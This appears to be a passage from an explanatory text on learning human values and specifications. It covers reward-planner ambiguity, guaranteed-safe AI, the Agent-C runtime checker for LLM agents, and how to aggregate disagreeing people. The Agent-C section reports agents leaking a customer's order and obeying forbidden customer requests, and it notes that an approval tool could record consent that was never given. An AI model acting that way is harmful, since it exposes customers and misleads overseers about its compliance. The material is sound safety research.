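They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can simply produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. For instance, suppose an owner carries parcels by hand and often leaves some in the hall. At least four explanations fit:

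| What the owner wants | How the owner acts |
|---|---|
| Every parcel delivered | Tries to deliver them, but forgets some |
| Exactly what happens, including the parcels left in the hall | Always does what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| No parcels delivered | Always pursues the opposite of what they want, and forgets some |

Watching a person for longer does not help, even if the observer eventually knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever a helper does with this knowledge, its regret (the reward it misses out on) is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

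Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and argue that this does not help here:

1. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
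2. The second and third explanations in the table consist of that description and a few simple instructions, so they are about as short as possible.
3. The fourth explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so the two have nearly the same length.
4. The first explanation must also specify the person's biases in detail, which probably makes it longer than the second and third.

The second and third steps assume a reasonable programming language, since for any explanation, one could design a language that makes it short. The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, where irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for something. A realistic account of a shopper would have to specify how strong this effect is for wine and for chocolate separately.

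They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which do not come from the observations. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. Chou and colleagues make such an assumption when they take the demonstrator to be satisfying the formula while trying to keep a cost function low.

### Are answers any different?

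Answering a question is also behaviour. If an owner's labels all fit H2, which requires a delivery at or after every pickup, Roy and Huang's learner returns H2. If we believed the owner always said the opposite of what they thought, the same labels would lead us to "not H2". More questions could not settle which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers. Assuming that the owner answers sincerely is very reasonable, and much weaker than assuming that everything they do is rational, but it still does not come from the data.

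The membership-respecting assumption is another example. It says how an owner's hidden standards limit the preferences they express, so it is the kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and does not show that the learner can do without one. It also has the same mirror image, because if a preference order is membership-respecting for a formula, the reversed order is membership-respecting for the negated formula. A learner that wrongly believed people always choose the worse of two rounds would therefore mistake acceptable rounds for unacceptable ones.

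Shah and colleagues give a case in which the assumption always holds. Suppose the owner prefers shorter routes and accepts any route below a certain length. Every unacceptable route is then longer than every acceptable one, so the owner never prefers an unacceptable route to an acceptable one. In general, the assumption is safe if preferences and verdicts come from the same scale, and risky if something else, such as how smoothly the robot moves, affects only the preferences.

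Contradictions between the owner's labels and comparisons can reveal some violations. But if smooth movement influences both, they may agree perfectly, and the learner will return a rule about smoothness.

### Proofs that depend on a specification

These doubts matter for proposals to prove that AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as infrastructure that already has to meet high standards, so they should meet standards at least as strict. It proposes that above some level of risk or capability, the developer should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety. The proposal combines three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model.

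Unlike testing, a proof covers every case in the model, including ones nobody thought to test. But as with any proof about a robot, the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification, even when the specification is learned from people. Nobody has a precise model of how a persuasive message affects a person, and a specification of "no harm" would have to satisfy all four conditions for value elicitation.

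A possible reply is to seek guarantees only in settings simple enough to describe. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that handle customer service by calling software tools. In one test, a model protected by an older safety system disclosed a customer's order without first checking who was asking. The paper's system, Agent-C, requires a successful identity check before any order lookup, and the order must belong to the person identified.

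Whenever the model proposes a tool call, a solver checks whether the trace with this call added could still end up satisfying all the rules. If not, the system rejects the call and makes the model try again. Kamath and colleagues prove that every accepted call keeps the trace within the rules. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, on ordinary customer requests.

| Setting | Followed the policy, alone / with Agent-C | Also completed the task, alone / with Agent-C |
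|---|---|---|
| Shop | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% |
| Airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% |

In 17 further shop scenarios, the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden. The model alone carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of runs, and with Agent-C it never did. So guarantees about sequences of actions are already practical in a narrow setting. But the airline agent followed every rule and still failed more than half of its tasks, because rules that forbid actions cover little of what customers need.

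### Who writes the rules

Kamath and colleagues translated the benchmark's written policy for each business into formulas by hand and did not learn any of these rules from customers. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft formulas from the shop's policy. With a smaller model as the agent, the drafted rules gave the same results as the handwritten ones (100% conformance and 42.1% of tasks completed). Rules can refer to stored data only through functions that the tools' developers provide, so the developers help decide what a rule can cover.

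Some actions require the customer's explicit approval, but the original tools left no record of it, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool solely to record that the customer agreed. This supplies the missing proposition, but if the model calls the tool when the customer has not agreed, the trace still shows an approval.

Translating even a short rule into a formula can lose part of its meaning. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card", while the formula accepts the original method or anything with "gift_card" in its name. Kamath and colleagues call the formula a faithful translation, but the printed condition doesn't check that the card already exists or belongs to the customer. Another part of the system might check this.

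### When people disagree

So far there has been one owner with one set of values, but a delivery robot may serve a whole household. Suppose Ana's rule is H2 (no pickup without a later delivery, and idling is fine), while Ben's is H3 (at least one pickup with a later delivery). The learner considers the four readings of "it should deliver what it picks up" and puts each question to whoever is at home:

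- Ana rejects p;d;p, which leaves H2 and H4. Ben then rejects an idle round, which leaves H4. The learner returns H4, a rule that neither of them holds, and nothing signals a problem.
- If the second question is about d instead, Ben rejects that too. H2 and H4 both accept d, so no candidate is left.

In the second case, Roy and Huang's learner would report failure, and Shah and colleagues' basic procedure would end with no candidates. Neither outcome shows that disagreement is the cause, since a single confused owner could have given the same answers.

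A majority vote on each trace can produce a rule that nobody wants, even though it seems fairer. Suppose Carla joins them with the rule H1 (at least one delivery).

| Trace | Carla (H1) | Ana (H2) | Ben (H3) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p;d;p | yes | no | yes | yes |
| d | yes | yes | no | yes |
| one empty step | no | yes | no | no |
| d;p | yes | no | no | no |

None of the four readings matches the last column. A learner with a larger hypothesis class could find a formula that matches it, "H3 or H4", but none of the three people asked for that formula. All three answered sincerely and consistently.

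Majority preferences can even contradict one another. If Carla ranks three rounds A, B, C from best to worst, Ana ranks them B, C, A, and Ben ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Shah and colleagues' method for handling mistakes would search this cycle for wrong answers, although there are none.

Reward learning avoids contradictions between people's preferences by treating disagreement as randomness. If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. It would fit the same difference if all 100 people were unsure and each had a 60% chance of choosing A. In the first case, 40 people may object strongly to A, but the fitted reward does not record this.

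The household could instead allow only rounds that everyone accepts. This protects each person from behaviour they object to, but it gives each person a veto, and if their demands conflict, there may be no round that everyone accepts. Choosing between a veto, a majority vote and giving the owner the final say is a decision about how the household should be run, and it cannot be settled by asking more queries.

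Someone also has to decide whom to ask. The airline supplies the rules, although they apply to its customers. In the house, the learner may question only the residents and never ask a guest asleep in the spare bedroom, whose consent the bedroom rule was meant to protect.
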